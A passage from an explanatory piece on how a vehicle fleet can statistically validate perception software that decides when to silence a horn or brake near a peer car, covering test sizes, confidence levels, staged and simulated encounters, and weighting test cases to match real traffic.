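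The fleet can again count encounters instead, by running the software in the background with the horn still active and recording each time it would have silenced the horn. The fleet then uses independent evidence, such as fixed cameras, to check whether the object was the peer. At 95% confidence, the formula requires about 30,000 accepted matches without an error for a limit of 1 in 10,000, and about three million for the braking limit of one in a million.

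A test that allows no errors would often reject a system that meets the limit. At the calculated depot odds, 30,000 matches would contain 1.4 errors on average, so the system would pass only about a quarter of the time. A developer could instead plan for 170,000 matches and accept up to ten errors, which still gives 95% confidence and would pass the same system about 84% of the time. The fleet of 3,000 cars considered earlier would collect that many matches in six nights, though again it should spread them over a longer period.

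The developer has to set the test size in advance, because extending a failed test until it passes gives a bad system extra chances to pass by luck. Betschinske and colleagues describe a sequential test that allows continuous evaluation, but its guarantee holds only if both error rates it compares are at least as strict as the requirement.

The braking limit is easier to test if the developer estimates separately how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the system fails in it, as ISO 21448 allows. If recordings show that a person is the sensed object in at most 1% of depot cases, the software may accept that person as Car B at most once in 10,000 attempts. Showing this takes about 37,000 encounters without a false match, which the fleet could stage with a dummy beside a hidden Car B. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95% confidence. The staged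 encounters would have to vary in lighting, clothing, distance and the way Car B is hidden, since repeating one easy arrangement would prove little.

Simulation can provide far more encounters. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) ran 707 million simulations of one conflict at a junction and found 1,028 failures, about 1.45 per million. These runs and 63.5 million of three other conflicts took three weeks on a computer cluster, so three million simulated depot encounters would be easy to run. But the researchers had set the sensor noise so that failures would occur at a reasonable rate, so the simulated car's failure rate is a poor guide to real cars. A depot simulation would need noise taken from recordings, including long periods of bad positions and cases in which the label and the position are both wrong at once.

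The mix of test cases also matters. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises evaluations that count failures without considering how often the test cases occur in real traffic. A simulation in which half the objects were people would produce the kerb odds, which are a hundred times higher than those in the depot. The developer can still use many pedestrian cases to find errors faster, but must then weight each case to match real traffic. If people make up 50% of the simulated cases and 1% of the real ones, each error involving a person counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of an error, and each simulated peer counts as 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 peers.

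According to *Validation Challenges of Safety of the Intended Functionalities (SOTIF) Risks/Hazards*, developers generally set a test's target as an acceptable number of false alarms. By that measure, holding back reactions would always look like an improvement, because it removes false alarms and the measure doesn't count reactions the car wrongly holds back. The test therefore needs a separate limit on those errors.

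Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of reducing road testing and found that none could fully replace it. They warned that even a small software change can alter a system's behaviour so much that earlier results no longer apply. An operator that updated its fleet's perception software every few weeks would have to repeat the staged and simulated tests for each version, and keep the horn active until the new version had enough matches of its own.
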